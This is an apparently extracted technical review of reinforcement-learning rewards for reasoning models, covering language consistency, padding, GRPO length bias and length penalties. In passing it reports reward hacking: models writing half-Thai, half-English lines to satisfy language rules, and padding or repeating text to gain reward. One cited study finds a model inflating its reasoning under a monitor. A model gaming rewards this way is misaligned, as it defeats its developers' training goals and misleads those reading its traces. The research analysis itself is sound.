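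Unlike a tag reward, a reward based on the share of words in the target language seldom cancels out, because the shares are rarely identical. Four correct outputs with scores of 0.999, 0.998, 0.997 and 0.996 would get advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, although the best and the worst differ by three words in a thousand. Differences this small may come from proper names or from mistakes by the program that identifies the language.

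### Coarser rules

The French company Mistral used a coarser rule for its first reasoning model. In early runs without any language constraint, it often saw outputs that mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. *Magistral* (2025) describes these outputs as coherent but undesirable for users. Mistral's remedy had four steps:

1. It translated 10% of its English problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian.
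2. For each output, a program removed formulas and code from the problem, the trace and the answer.
3. A fastText classifier, a small and fast program for labelling text, identified the language of each of the three parts.
4. If all three parts had the same label, the output earned an extra 0.1.

In Mistral's scheme, a well-formatted output earns 0.1 and a correct answer adds 0.9, so the language bonus, also 0.1, is worth a ninth as much as correctness. Mistral subtracts the group's mean but divides by a standard deviation taken over a much larger batch, so even in a group of otherwise correct outputs, a lapse in language counts for a ninth as much as a wrong answer. The classifier gives one label to the whole trace, so a French trace with a few English terms should still earn the bonus. Mistral translated problems into only six languages but found that the model could reason in others too.

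Several later recipes use some version of this reward. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports that MAI-Thinking-1, a 2026 reasoning model, uses such a reward to suppress language switching, as Magistral does. *ReasonXL* (2026) weights its fastText language score at 0.2 in each of four languages and adds a separate repetition penalty. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) score the trace line by line and raise the required share of target-language lines during training. The table compares the rules of five recipes.

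| Recipe | What the program checks | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Share of words in the target language | Adds 0 to 1 |
| *Magistral* | Whether problem, trace and answer have the same language label | Adds 0.1 if they do |
| *Think Natively* | Whether the question's language is the only one detected in the trace and the answer | Subtracts 1 if it is not |
| Dobler and colleagues | Whether the trace is in the rewarded language | Adds half the accuracy reward, for correct answers only |
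| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Whether enough lines are in the target language | Adds 0.1, for correct answers only |

If a model earns the language reward only when its answer is correct, it cannot make up for lost accuracy by giving wrong answers in the right language. Lowering the reward's weight is a milder precaution. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), which studies models that answer questions from retrieved documents, halves the weight of its language reward so that the reward does not dominate early training and lead the model to use less of the evidence.

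That paper's reward scores the language of the answer, which doesn't reliably match the language of the trace. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested OLMo-3-7B-Think on Chinese mathematics problems. On the easiest problems, 77.6% of its answers were in Chinese, but few of its traces were. On problems of medium difficulty, only 13.9% of its answers were in Chinese. A developer who wants traces in the user's language has to score the language of the traces.

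None of these rules can teach a model to reason in a language it never reasons in, because GRPO can only reinforce outputs that the model writes. Dobler and colleagues therefore rewarded reasoning in a language other than English only where at least 2.5% of the model's traces already used that language before training. After training, 94.9% of traces on questions in the training language were in that language. On questions in languages outside the training data, models trained in a single language reasoned in the language of the question only 35% of the time, and in their training language 51% of the time. Training on eleven languages together solved this.

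Wang, Liu and colleagues instead start by fine-tuning the model on English traces with 30% of the lines translated into the target language. Reinforcement learning then begins with a threshold of 10% of lines in the target language. Every 40 steps, the threshold rises by ten percentage points, up to 95%, if at least 90% of the correct, well-formed outputs meet it.

### What it costs in accuracy

Magistral Medium solved 73.6% of the AIME 2024 problems in English. On translated versions, where it reasoned entirely in the language of the question, it solved between 63.7% (Chinese) and 69.3% (Spanish). Mistral mentions the language constraint as a possible cause of the lower scores, but also notes that the model showed a similar gap before reasoning training, so the constraint may have added little.

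Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a clearer test in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, using six open models and the same questions while changing only the language of the trace. They started each trace with a sentence in the desired language, such as "By request, I will start thinking in" followed by the language's name, and let the model continue. The table shows the results for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs, averaged over eleven languages.

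| Test | Traces in the requested language | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 46.3% → 97.9% | 25.5% → 17.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.3% → 96.6% | 40.3% → 33.4% |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 94.0% → 98.8% | 70.2% → 71.7% |

The loss in accuracy was large on hard questions, and only smaller models lost accuracy on easy ones. The loss may be smaller outside mathematics and science. *MET* (2026), on moral reasoning in several languages, found that a 4-billion-parameter model scored 2.17 points lower on average when forced to reason in the user's language.

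These experiments made a model reason in a language it had little practice reasoning in, so they may overstate how much accuracy a trained model would lose. But a little practice did not eliminate the loss. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 translated solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. Almost all its traces were then in the requested language for Thai and Telugu, and around 80% for Japanese, but accuracy still fell. With 250 examples, accuracy recovered only marginally.

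Reinforcement learning gives a model far more practice. Wang, Liu and colleagues compared three ways of training Qwen3-8B-Base: an accuracy reward alone, that reward plus a bonus like Mistral's, and their own gradual method. The figures below are averages over French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai.

| Training | Accuracy, competition problems | Lines in target language | Accuracy, easier problems | Lines in target language |
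|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reward only | 40.0% | 7.3% | 81.2% | 20.7% |
| With 0.1 language bonus | 31.8% | 98.2% | 77.2% | 98.2% |
| Gradual method | 38.3% | 97.6% | 79.0% | 98.5% |

A bonus of 0.1 was enough to change the language of almost the whole trace, but it lowered accuracy on the harder problems by about eight points. It also lowered accuracy on competition problems posed in English, from 46.1% to 39.8%. A model has no need to switch out of English on those problems, so part of the drop probably came from what the model failed to learn during training and not from the language it used in the test.

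The gradual method avoided most of the loss, and with a 4-billion-parameter model it did as well as training with the accuracy reward alone. But it started from different example traces than the other two runs, so the comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from raising the threshold slowly.

A heavier reward can lower accuracy more. In *Beyond English-Centric Training*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on German problems. With an accuracy reward alone, the model never answered German questions consistently in German, and it averaged 61.4% on mathematics questions in six languages. Adding an instruction to use the language of the question left German consistency at zero and accuracy at 60.5%. When the researchers also made language consistency half of the reward, consistency reached 99.9% and accuracy fell to 52.0%. The instruction alone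 had lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so most of the loss must be due to the reward.

Dobler and colleagues found much smaller gaps, of 1.3 to 4.1 points, between reasoning in English and in the user's language. They suggest that sustained training in the target language explains the difference from earlier work. They also rewarded language only in correct answers, which may have helped. But their average leaves out languages in which a model almost never reasoned initially, and enforcing those probably loses the most points. Even among the languages they included, the smallest Gemma model lost more than ten points on easy mathematics in Spanish, Thai and Swahili.

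DeepSeek's slight loss on coding is therefore not a reliable guide to the loss in other languages. Its training data was mostly in English and Chinese, the languages its models know best. Keeping the trace in Swahili so that a Swahili speaker can read it may make the answers noticeably worse.

### Consistent traces that still mislead

One example from Huang and colleagues is a German question about a mathematics club's bake sale. The club sells 54 biscuits at three for a dollar, 20 cupcakes at two dollars each and 35 brownies at a dollar each, and spends 15 dollars on baking. The model trained without a language reward reasons mainly in English and gets the correct profit, 78 dollars. The model trained with the reward reasons in German, calls the sets of three biscuits "Doppelsätze" (double sets), calculates revenue of 91 dollars instead of 93, and gives the profit as 76.

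Under their formula, both outputs earn 0.5, one for being correct and the other for being in German. They tie because the weights are equal, and with a smaller language bonus the correct answer would rank first. But whatever the weight, a sound German derivation and a faulty one would get the same language score.

The score also doesn't depend on whether the text contributes to the answer. A trace containing only the word "Okay" is entirely in English and scores 1.0, as does a fluent English derivation that omits the hint that decided the answer. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the surface language of the traces and did not test whether the models used them to reach their answers. Catching these faults requires a reward that judges content, which has its own risks.

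A reward based on the share of words in the target language penalizes scattered English terms in a Chinese trace as much as an unbroken English paragraph of equal length, although the paragraph is harder to follow. A model can also raise its score without making the trace more readable. If 50 words of a 500-word trace are in English, the trace scores 0.90. Adding 500 words of filler in the target language raises the score to 0.95, with every English word still in place. The formula would reward this kind of padding, though no experiment has shown that DeepSeek's reward led to it.

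Researchers have observed models gaming rules that judge the output as a whole. In discussing this problem, Wang, Liu and colleagues print a trace in which line after line opens with a short piece of Thai and continues with formulas and scraps of English, such as "up to number less than 2010". They also reproduced the method of *Think Natively*, which has the strictest rule in the table of recipes. With that method, about 94% of the lines in the 8-billion-parameter model's traces on competition problems were in the target language, compared with 98% with the simple bonus. They attribute the lower share to reward hacking. Scoring each line separately makes this kind of gaming harder, although a line can still mix two languages.

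### Setting the style by example

DeepSeek did not rely on the reward alone. Before R1's reinforcement learning, it fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable traces, a step it calls a cold start. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how it made them:

1. R1-Zero wrote several traces for each of thousands of problems.
2. A program kept those with a correct answer and a readable format, and discarded traces with repetition or mixed languages.
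3. People rewrote some of the traces in a natural, conversational style.
4. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, used these as patterns for rewriting more. To remove language mixing, its instructions were to "Translate the thinking process to the same language as the question."
5. People checked the results.

Training on examples can teach a model features that a word count cannot measure. DeepSeek wanted first-person traces that begin by understanding the problem, then reason in detail, reflect and check. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek chose this style mainly to please users, and it warns that they may trust such vivid reasoning more than they should. Users may also overestimate how faithful the traces are, because the model learns to imitate text that people and another model have tidied up, and tidying an account of a solution does not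 necessarily make it a more accurate account of how the model found it.

DeepSeek used the second method after the first stage of reinforcement learning. It had the partly trained model write several solutions to each problem in a large set and kept the correct ones. It then removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks, because the output was sometimes "chaotic and difficult to read". DeepSeek used the remaining reasoning examples, about 600,000, for another round of fine-tuning. The model that wrote these traces had already been trained with the language reward, so the reward had apparently not made all of them readable. DeepSeek does not report how many traces it removed for each reason.

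A filter and a reward can apply the same test with different effects. Suppose a correct solution contains one paragraph in the wrong language. Under GRPO, the solution may get an advantage of −1.73, which makes every part of it less likely, including the good mathematics. A filter only leaves the solution out of the next round of training, but it can still discard useful patterns along with untidy ones. For example, a filter on code blocks would remove the solutions in code that made Qwen2.5-Math-7B more accurate.

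The influence of examples can fade. In DeepSeek's ablation, the small model had learned from readable traces but still drifted away from a single language once reinforcement learning began, until the language reward stopped it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek model did not drift, but its run was short. DeepSeek kept the language reward in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning but still saw mixed languages there, particularly when the prompts came in several languages. DeepSeek tested only the reward separately, so it is unknown how much the cold start and the filtering each contributed to R1's readability.

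## Padding and repetition

A reasoning trace can stay in one language, with every tag in place, and still repeat the same paragraph ten times. Such repetition is padding, text that lengthens the trace without helping to reach the answer. Some developers encourage padding by rewarding length directly. Others leave length out of the reward but still encourage padding, because their training algorithm penalises a long wrong answer less per token than a short one.

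### Paying for length

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, introduced a length reward to keep traces under control. They had fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long traces and then trained them with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. The traces grew until many ran out of space. Accuracy then fell, because a trace that stops at the limit has no answer. Their new reward depended on both correctness and length:

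| Output | Reward when very short | Reward when close to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2 | +1 |
| Wrong | −10 | 0 |
| Cut off at the limit | – | −10 |

The cosine reward is named for the curve it follows between these values. It favours short correct answers and encourages the model to think for longer when its answer is likely to be wrong.

The reward also encourages padding. With a limit of 14,336 tokens, a wrong answer of 3,584 tokens scores about −8.5 and one of 10,752 tokens about −1.5. Tripling the length adds 7 points, while correcting the longer answer would add only another 2.6. On a question the model cannot solve, it can raise the reward only by adding text, whatever the text says.

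At first the cosine reward stabilized trace lengths and raised accuracy, as intended. After enough training, however, Llama began to lengthen its traces on hard questions by repeating itself. It also wrote "alternatively," less often, which Yeo and colleagues take as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches. The pressure to lengthen traces was strongest when training accuracy was low, because more outputs then received the reward for wrong answers.

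In another run, Yeo and colleagues gave wrong answers no reward and correct answers a reward that rose with length, from 0 to 10. Traces became far longer despite a penalty for repetition, and test scores fell because the model often ran out of space before finishing. Traces also grew longer as the reward for a correct answer shrank relative to that for a wrong one. The researchers interpret this as learned risk aversion, in which the model keeps writing until it is confident enough to commit to an answer.

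*Gazal-R1* (2025), a paper on a medical reasoning model, reports that the model's outputs gradually grew longer under the same kind of reward, and takes this as a sign of more thorough reasoning. Length alone cannot support that conclusion, because Llama's outputs also grew longer through repetition.

A developer can also create a length bonus by accident. *ERR+* (2026) describes a reward for each drop in the model's uncertainty during a trace. Adding up the drops would favour long traces whatever their quality. Dividing the total by the length would penalise the longer traces that hard problems need, so the method divides by the logarithm of the length.

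Rewards based on a ratio, such as DeepSeek's language-consistency reward, can also favour padding. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave a model two questions at once and rewarded it for answering the second correctly. From this reward they subtracted the share of its reasoning spent on the second question. If the model writes 200 tokens on each question, the penalty is 0.5. If it writes 1,800 tokens on the first question, the penalty falls to 0.1, although the reasoning on the second is no shorter. After they added a monitor, the model inflated its reasoning on the first question. Deleting that reasoning did not reduce its accuracy on the second.

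### Penalising repeated text

Yeo and colleagues countered the repetition with a simple program:

1. It moves along the output one token at a time, looking at 40 tokens together.
2. It checks whether the same 40 tokens, in the same order, have appeared earlier.
3. If they have, it gives each token in the repeated passage a penalty of 0.05.

In the example above, the cosine reward increases the reward for a wrong answer by about 0.001 for each extra token. The penalty for repeating text is therefore about fifty times the gain from the added length.

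The penalty also applies to the repeated tokens. Yeo and colleagues trained with PPO, which, unlike GRPO, can give different parts of an output different advantages. They found that the penalty worked better when its influence on earlier tokens faded with distance. In one comparison, making it fade slightly raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 55.7% to 58.0%.

With the penalty, Llama wrote shorter traces and scored better. The conference version, *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2025), adds a test on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, without prior fine-tuning. After 80 steps, its average score on four tests was 45.1% with the plain accuracy reward, 46.9% with the cosine reward, and 46.8% with the cosine reward and the repetition penalty together. The penalty barely changed accuracy in this experiment, possibly because repetition had not yet become a problem.

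The rule catches only exact copies. A model that changed one word in every 40 tokens could restate the same argument indefinitely without a penalty. The rule also penalises some useful repetition, such as copying out a long equation to correct one term.

### How GRPO favours long wrong answers

Length can grow without any length bonus because of how GRPO averages over tokens. The original version divides each output's contribution by its own length. Leaving aside clipping, each token in output $i$ has the weight

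$$w_i = \frac{A_i}{|o_i|}$$

where $A_i$ is the output's advantage and $|o_i|$ is its length in tokens.

| Output | Length | Advantage | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1,000 | −1 | −0.001 |
| Wrong | 4,000 | −1 | −0.00025 |
| Correct | 1,000 | +1 | +0.001 |
| Correct | 4,000 | +1 | +0.00025 |

The update penalises each token of a 4,000-token wrong answer a quarter as much as each token of a 1,000-token one. Training therefore favours longer wrong answers. It also favours shorter correct answers, because each of their tokens gets more reinforcement. Whether traces get longer or shorter overall depends on how often the model is right, so hard questions tend to lengthen them and easy ones tend to shorten them.

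Advantages from format rewards are also divided by output length, so an output that runs to 4,000 tokens without closing its reasoning block gets a smaller penalty per token than a short output with the same fault. This partly offsets the tendency of tag rules to shorten traces.

Liu and colleagues proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It divides each output's loss by a constant, such as the maximum length allowed, instead of by the output's length, so every token with the same advantage has the same weight. It also doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation.

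"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With GRPO, outputs kept getting longer even as reward gains slowed. Dr. GRPO curbed this growth and made wrong answers on five mathematics tests substantially shorter, with similar accuracy. The reward had no length or format term, so no such rule can explain the growth. But Dr. GRPO removes two steps from GRPO, division by response length and division by the standard deviation of rewards, so the comparison does not show how much of the effect came from the division by length.

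Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five public PPO codebases they checked, although PPO's formula does not include it. One was OpenRLHF, which Yeo and colleagues used, so the division may have contributed to the growth they saw with the plain accuracy reward. It may also account for part of the growth in R1-Zero's traces, which many people took as a sign of deeper reasoning.

### How large the effect is

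Other experiments support the direction of this bias. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compared two versions of a supervised training method and found that the one trained on both correct and incorrect outputs produced longer text than the one trained only on correct outputs.

The size of the length bias is less certain. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias has little effect in GRPO because the contributions of correct and incorrect outputs roughly balance. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm in which correct outputs dominate the updates and responses become shorter.

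Some measured changes are small. In *R$^2$PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO lengthened wrong answers to school mathematics problems from 281 to 295 tokens and left correct ones at 212. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) strengthens the penalty on long wrong answers, which shortened them by only 1% in one test and 3% in another. But all these outputs averaged under 800 tokens, so the effect could be larger in models that write thousands. *ERR+* reports that GRPO lengthened one model's answers to science questions from 6,266 to 7,440 tokens while accuracy stayed at about 52%, but this result does not isolate the cause of the extra length.

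*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO, which removes the division, reduces bias but makes updates noisier.

### Outputs that run out of space

Every training run needs a maximum output length, and developers usually mark outputs wrong if they reach it. *DAPO* (2025), on a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that this can punish sound reasoning for being long. Its developers first left cut-off outputs out of the update, and their model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 30% to 36%.

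They later added a gradual penalty, which begins before the limit:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |o| \le 16{,}384 \\[4pt] \dfrac{16{,}384 - |o|}{4{,}096} & \text{if } 16{,}384 < |o| \le 20{,}480 \\[4pt] -1 & \text{if } |o| > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

In this system a correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, before any length penalty. With the penalty, a correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5, and one that just fits within the limit earns 0, which is still better than a short wrong answer. The score rose from 38% to 41% with this penalty. The developers added their techniques one after another, so each gain may depend on the order.

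Like a small format reward, a small length penalty could determine the ranking of outputs in a group whose answers are all correct or all wrong. The full DAPO system avoids this by discarding such groups. The remaining groups contain both correct and wrong answers, so length can change the ranking but is never the only source of differences in reward.

*DAPO* also changes the averaging, dividing by the total number of tokens in the group so that a token in a long output weighs as much as one in a short output. The developers noticed that very long outputs often contained gibberish and repeated words, which the original averaging did too little to discourage. The change added only one point of accuracy but made training more stable. It also makes the model learn more from good long traces.

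The gradual penalty remains in use. *ReSPO* (2026) starts it at 4,096 tokens and reaches the full −1 at the output limit. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) adapts it to agents that must work within different budgets.

### Accuracy peaks at an intermediate length

If longer traces were mostly padding, shortening them would not reduce accuracy. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three models many times, varying how strongly the training discouraged length, and plotted each trained model's accuracy against its average output length.

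In many cases accuracy rose with length, peaked and then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base solved 24.7% of problems with about 6,600 tokens per answer. The version without a length penalty solved 19.5% with more than 12,000. The pattern also appeared on programming tasks. It was weaker for Qwen3-1.7B, where the version without a penalty matched or slightly outperformed the best penalised one.

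To find out why, Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem and identified the most common one. Mode accuracy is the share of problems on which this answer is correct. Mode leakage is the average share of samples that give some other answer:

$$\text{mode leakage} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - p_q^{\text{mode}}\right)$$

Here $Q$ is the set of problems and $p_q^{\text{mode}}$ is the share of samples that give the most common answer to problem $q$. If six of ten samples give the correct answer and four give other answers, the problem counts as solved for mode accuracy, and its leakage is 0.4.

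Mode accuracy, the accuracy of the most common answer, kept rising with length even where ordinary accuracy had stopped improving, so the additional text was not all padding. But leakage also rose, and single answers became more erratic. Longer reasoning may therefore help a developer who samples many answers and takes the most common one, but leave a user who reads a single trace worse off. These measures cover only lengths and answers, so they do not show how much of the additional text was repetition.

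### Text that says nothing but still helps

Some text that looks like padding can improve the answer. A transformer performs calculations at every token, including a dot, and later tokens can use the results. A row of dots therefore allows more computation before the answer, even though it is meaningless to a reader. Researchers call such text filler tokens.

Early tests of whether filler text helps models were mostly negative. In 2023, researchers replaced commercial models' reasoning traces with dots and saw no benefit. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that small transformers could learn to use filler, but only after training on worked reasoning that suited the task and whose steps could be computed in parallel.

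More recent models can benefit from filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked models to answer immediately, with or without filler between the question and the answer. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, improved from 31% to 46% when the researchers supplied an empty reasoning block followed by filler. It also improved when it wrote the filler itself.

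To test whether the model used the filler, the researchers copied its internal values at the dots from one problem into another with the same arithmetic but a different intermediate result. The answer changed in 35% of cases, and in 6% it matched the source problem's answer. They also recovered hidden intermediate results from the model's internal activity in 82% to 94% of examples. The problems were simple and had clear intermediate values, so these results may not hold for vaguer reasoning.

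Filler does not help every model. Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45.8% to 57.0% on arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplication, while GLM-5 showed no significant gain on either. In one multiplication test with another model, filler helped even when the researchers kept information in the question from reaching it, so some of the benefit must come from something other than work on the problem. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found that the best type and amount of filler also varied among smaller models, and that too much of the wrong type sharply reduced accuracy.

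Baherwani and colleagues found little support for the idea that reinforcement learning lengthens traces because extra tokens let the model do more computation. When they trained Qwen3-235B with filler in its prompts, it quickly came to prefer certain kinds, such as lists of colours and fruits, but the filler gave no lasting advantage in tests. Most of these experiments also stop the model from reasoning in words, so they do not show that repetition in an ordinary trace helps the model compute.

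A researcher can separate the possibilities by deleting a passage and, in another run, replacing it with neutral tokens:

| Effect of deleting the passage | Effect of replacing it | Likely role of the passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Padding |
| Answer gets worse | None | Room to compute, or a cue to continue |
| Answer gets worse | Answer gets worse | Its content matters |

In another of their two-question experiments, Baherwani and colleagues deleted the reasoning on the first question, and accuracy on the second fell from 96.5% to 94.4%. Replacing the reasoning with a single random token restored the lost accuracy. One token allows very little extra computation, so the model was probably using the first question's reasoning as a cue.

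### What padding costs and how to measure it

Padding makes a trace take longer to read. At about three words for every four tokens and 250 words a minute, a 12,000-token trace takes 36 minutes to read and a 6,600-token trace about 20. Repetition also encourages skimming, so a reader may miss the one version of a paragraph in which a number changes.

Average length is a poor measure of padding, since it also rises when a model does more useful work. Several other measures are more informative:

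- The share of outputs that reach the length limit, alongside the average length of those that finish. Zeng and colleagues tracked both because unstable training can fill the available space with repetition and inflate the overall average.
- The lengths of correct and wrong answers, reported separately. If only wrong answers grow, the length bias in GRPO is one possible cause.
- The share of tokens in repeated passages. If a 100-token passage appears three times in a 1,000-token trace, the two extra copies make up 20% of it. The program that Yeo and colleagues used as a penalty can measure this without affecting training.
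- The amount of text that a model can learn to do without.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that its method cut a small model's average output from 9,988 to 4,367 tokens while raising accuracy from 42.3% to 46.5%. These figures overstate how much of the text was dispensable, because the model also improved through reinforcement learning. With similar training and no length penalty, it averaged 6,613 tokens and 45.7% accuracy, which suggests that about a third of the text was dispensable.

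## Length penalties and what shortened traces leave out

An accuracy reward gives a model no reason to leave out unnecessary text, because a correct answer earns the same reward whether it takes 50 tokens or 2,000 (*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, 2026). In an extreme example from *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs wrote more than a page about apples, number lines, Boolean algebra, the Peano axioms and Euclid before it answered that 1 + 1 is 2.

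Developers pay to generate reasoning traces. The model computes each new token from all the earlier ones, so computation grows roughly with the square of the trace's length, and memory grows in proportion to it. Long traces also keep users waiting and use more energy. Arora and Zanette warn that a company might have to run a reasoning model at a loss to match a competitor's product.

Asking for brevity did not work on the models tested in one study. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 3,435 tokens when told to answer competition-style problems in fewer than 256, and 3,815 when allowed 4,096. Developers therefore include length in the reward.

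### A penalty relative to other correct answers

Arora and Zanette's rule lowers the reward of a correct answer according to its length:

$$R = \text{accuracy} \times \bigl(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\bigr), \qquad z = \frac{\text{length} - \mu}{s}$$

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean length $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ cover only the correct outputs to the same question, so $z$ measures how long an output is compared with them. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns $z$ into a number between 0 and 1. The developer chooses $\alpha$, which sets how strong the penalty is.

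Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.4, and the correct outputs to a question average 4,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,000:

| Length of correct output | $z$ | $\sigma(z)$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 tokens | −1 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| 4,000 tokens | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 5,000 tokens | +1 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

A correct output of any length receives a reward above 0.6, and a wrong one receives zero. The rule therefore has no effect on a question where every output is wrong. If it also penalised length in wrong answers, it would favour the shortest wrong answer on such a question and so teach the model to give up quickly. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* cites earlier work in which penalising only correct answers made training more stable, but describes the reason as an open question.

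Because the rule compares outputs for the same question, a 10,000-token trace on a hard problem can receive a higher reward than a 600-token trace on an easy one. But the comparison also means that the pressure to shorten traces continues however short they become, because some are still longer than average. If only two outputs in a group are correct, the shorter has a $z$ of −1 and the longer +1, whether they differ by ten tokens or ten thousand.

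Arora and Zanette turn rewards into advantages by subtracting the average reward of the other outputs in the group. In the table's two groups of four outputs, a short output has a $z$ of −1 and a long one has a $z$ of +1.

| Group | Short and correct | Long and correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two short and correct, two long and correct | +0.12 | −0.12 | – |
| One short and correct, one long and correct, two wrong | +0.66 | +0.41 | −0.53 |

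Training discourages a long correct answer only when most answers in its group are correct. On questions the model often gets wrong, training still reinforces long correct answers, though less than short ones.

GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, but Arora and Zanette deliberately do not. With an $\alpha$ of 0.05, the advantages in the first group would be about +0.015 and −0.015. Dividing by the standard deviation would make them +1 and −1, just as it would with an $\alpha$ of 0.4, so the developer would lose control over the strength of the penalty. When they tried the division with an $\alpha$ of 0.05, outputs shortened rapidly and accuracy fell too.

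### How much shorter the outputs become

Training took only 100 steps on about 3,200 mathematics problems. The table gives average output lengths and accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model. The figures for trained models are averages over three runs.

| Model | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,547 tokens, 92.0% | 4,086 tokens, 93.2% | 12,837 tokens, 56.3% |
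| $\alpha = 0$ | 1,271 tokens, 92.6% | 3,416 tokens, 92.7% | 11,800 tokens, 54.1% |
| $\alpha = 0.1$ | 528 tokens, 90.3% | 2,568 tokens, 91.0% | 10,802 tokens, 53.0% |
| $\alpha = 0.4$ | 133 tokens, 83.6% | 1,678 tokens, 84.4% | 8,798 tokens, 49.9% |

The strongest penalty shortened outputs by 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but by only 31% on the AIME. Arora and Zanette suggest that answers to easy problems contain more text that can be cut. The original model's correct answers varied more in length, relative to their average, on GSM8K than on the AIME.

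Outputs also became shorter with an $\alpha$ of zero, so the penalty does not explain all of the shortening. The training software divided each output's contribution by its length, which favours short correct answers. When Arora and Zanette removed this division, the average reduction in length across the three tests fell from 15% to under 1%, although outputs on GSM8K still shrank by 12%. The run with an $\alpha$ of zero is therefore a fairer baseline than the original model for measuring the penalty's effect.

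Reinforcement learning also did much better than fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on its own shortest correct solutions, which reduced its AIME accuracy from 56.3% to 18.3%.

### Fixed token budgets

A simpler rule sets a token limit and ignores everything after it. *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 1 if a correct answer appears within the first $L$ tokens and 0 otherwise. The limit starts at 4,000 tokens and drops to 3,000 and then 2,000 as the model adapts to each. The prompt states the current limit.

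Under a fixed length limit, a correct answer that is too long gets the same reward as a wrong one. If 8 of 16 outputs are correct and within the limit, 4 are correct but too long, and 4 are wrong, GRPO gives the first 8 an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Arora and Zanette's rule would rank the 4 long answers above the wrong ones. However, once every output fits, a fixed limit stops favoring further cuts to traces that are already short.

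In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs, the method cut the average output length across four mathematics tests from 10,355 to 3,574 tokens, and accuracy rose slightly, from 56.8% to 57.4%. In QwQ-32B, a larger model that had already been through reinforcement learning, the average length fell from 8,763 to 4,494 tokens and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 82.4%. Part of that loss arose because Hou and colleagues kept the version of each model with the shortest outputs among those that had lost no more than a tenth of their accuracy on earlier AIME problems.

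After training with a limit of 2,000 tokens, QwQ-32B still averaged 7,631 tokens on AIME 2024. Hou and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can still reason at length when a problem requires it. Training may also have failed to teach the model to shorten its answers to hard problems. If no correct answer to a hard problem fits the limit, every output scores zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

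In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) report that a recipe with plain truncation at a length limit cut output length by more than 70% and still achieved higher accuracy than all the earlier methods they compared. They attribute the accuracy losses in earlier work to poor optimisation. One of their changes, normalising rewards over a whole batch of questions, avoids the problem Arora and Zanette found with normalising within each group.

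L1, a method by Aggarwal and Welleck, lets the user set the length of the model's reasoning. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the prompt gives a number of tokens for the model to think for, and the reward depends on both correctness and how well the output meets that target. Arora and Zanette's $\alpha$ controls how brief the model tends to be in general, not the length of any particular answer.

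| Rule | What determines the reward of a correct answer | When the pressure stops |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette | Length compared with other correct answers to the question | When all correct answers are equally long |
| *ThinkPrune* | Whether the answer appears before the limit | When every output fits |
| L1 | Length compared with the number in the prompt | When outputs meet the requested length |

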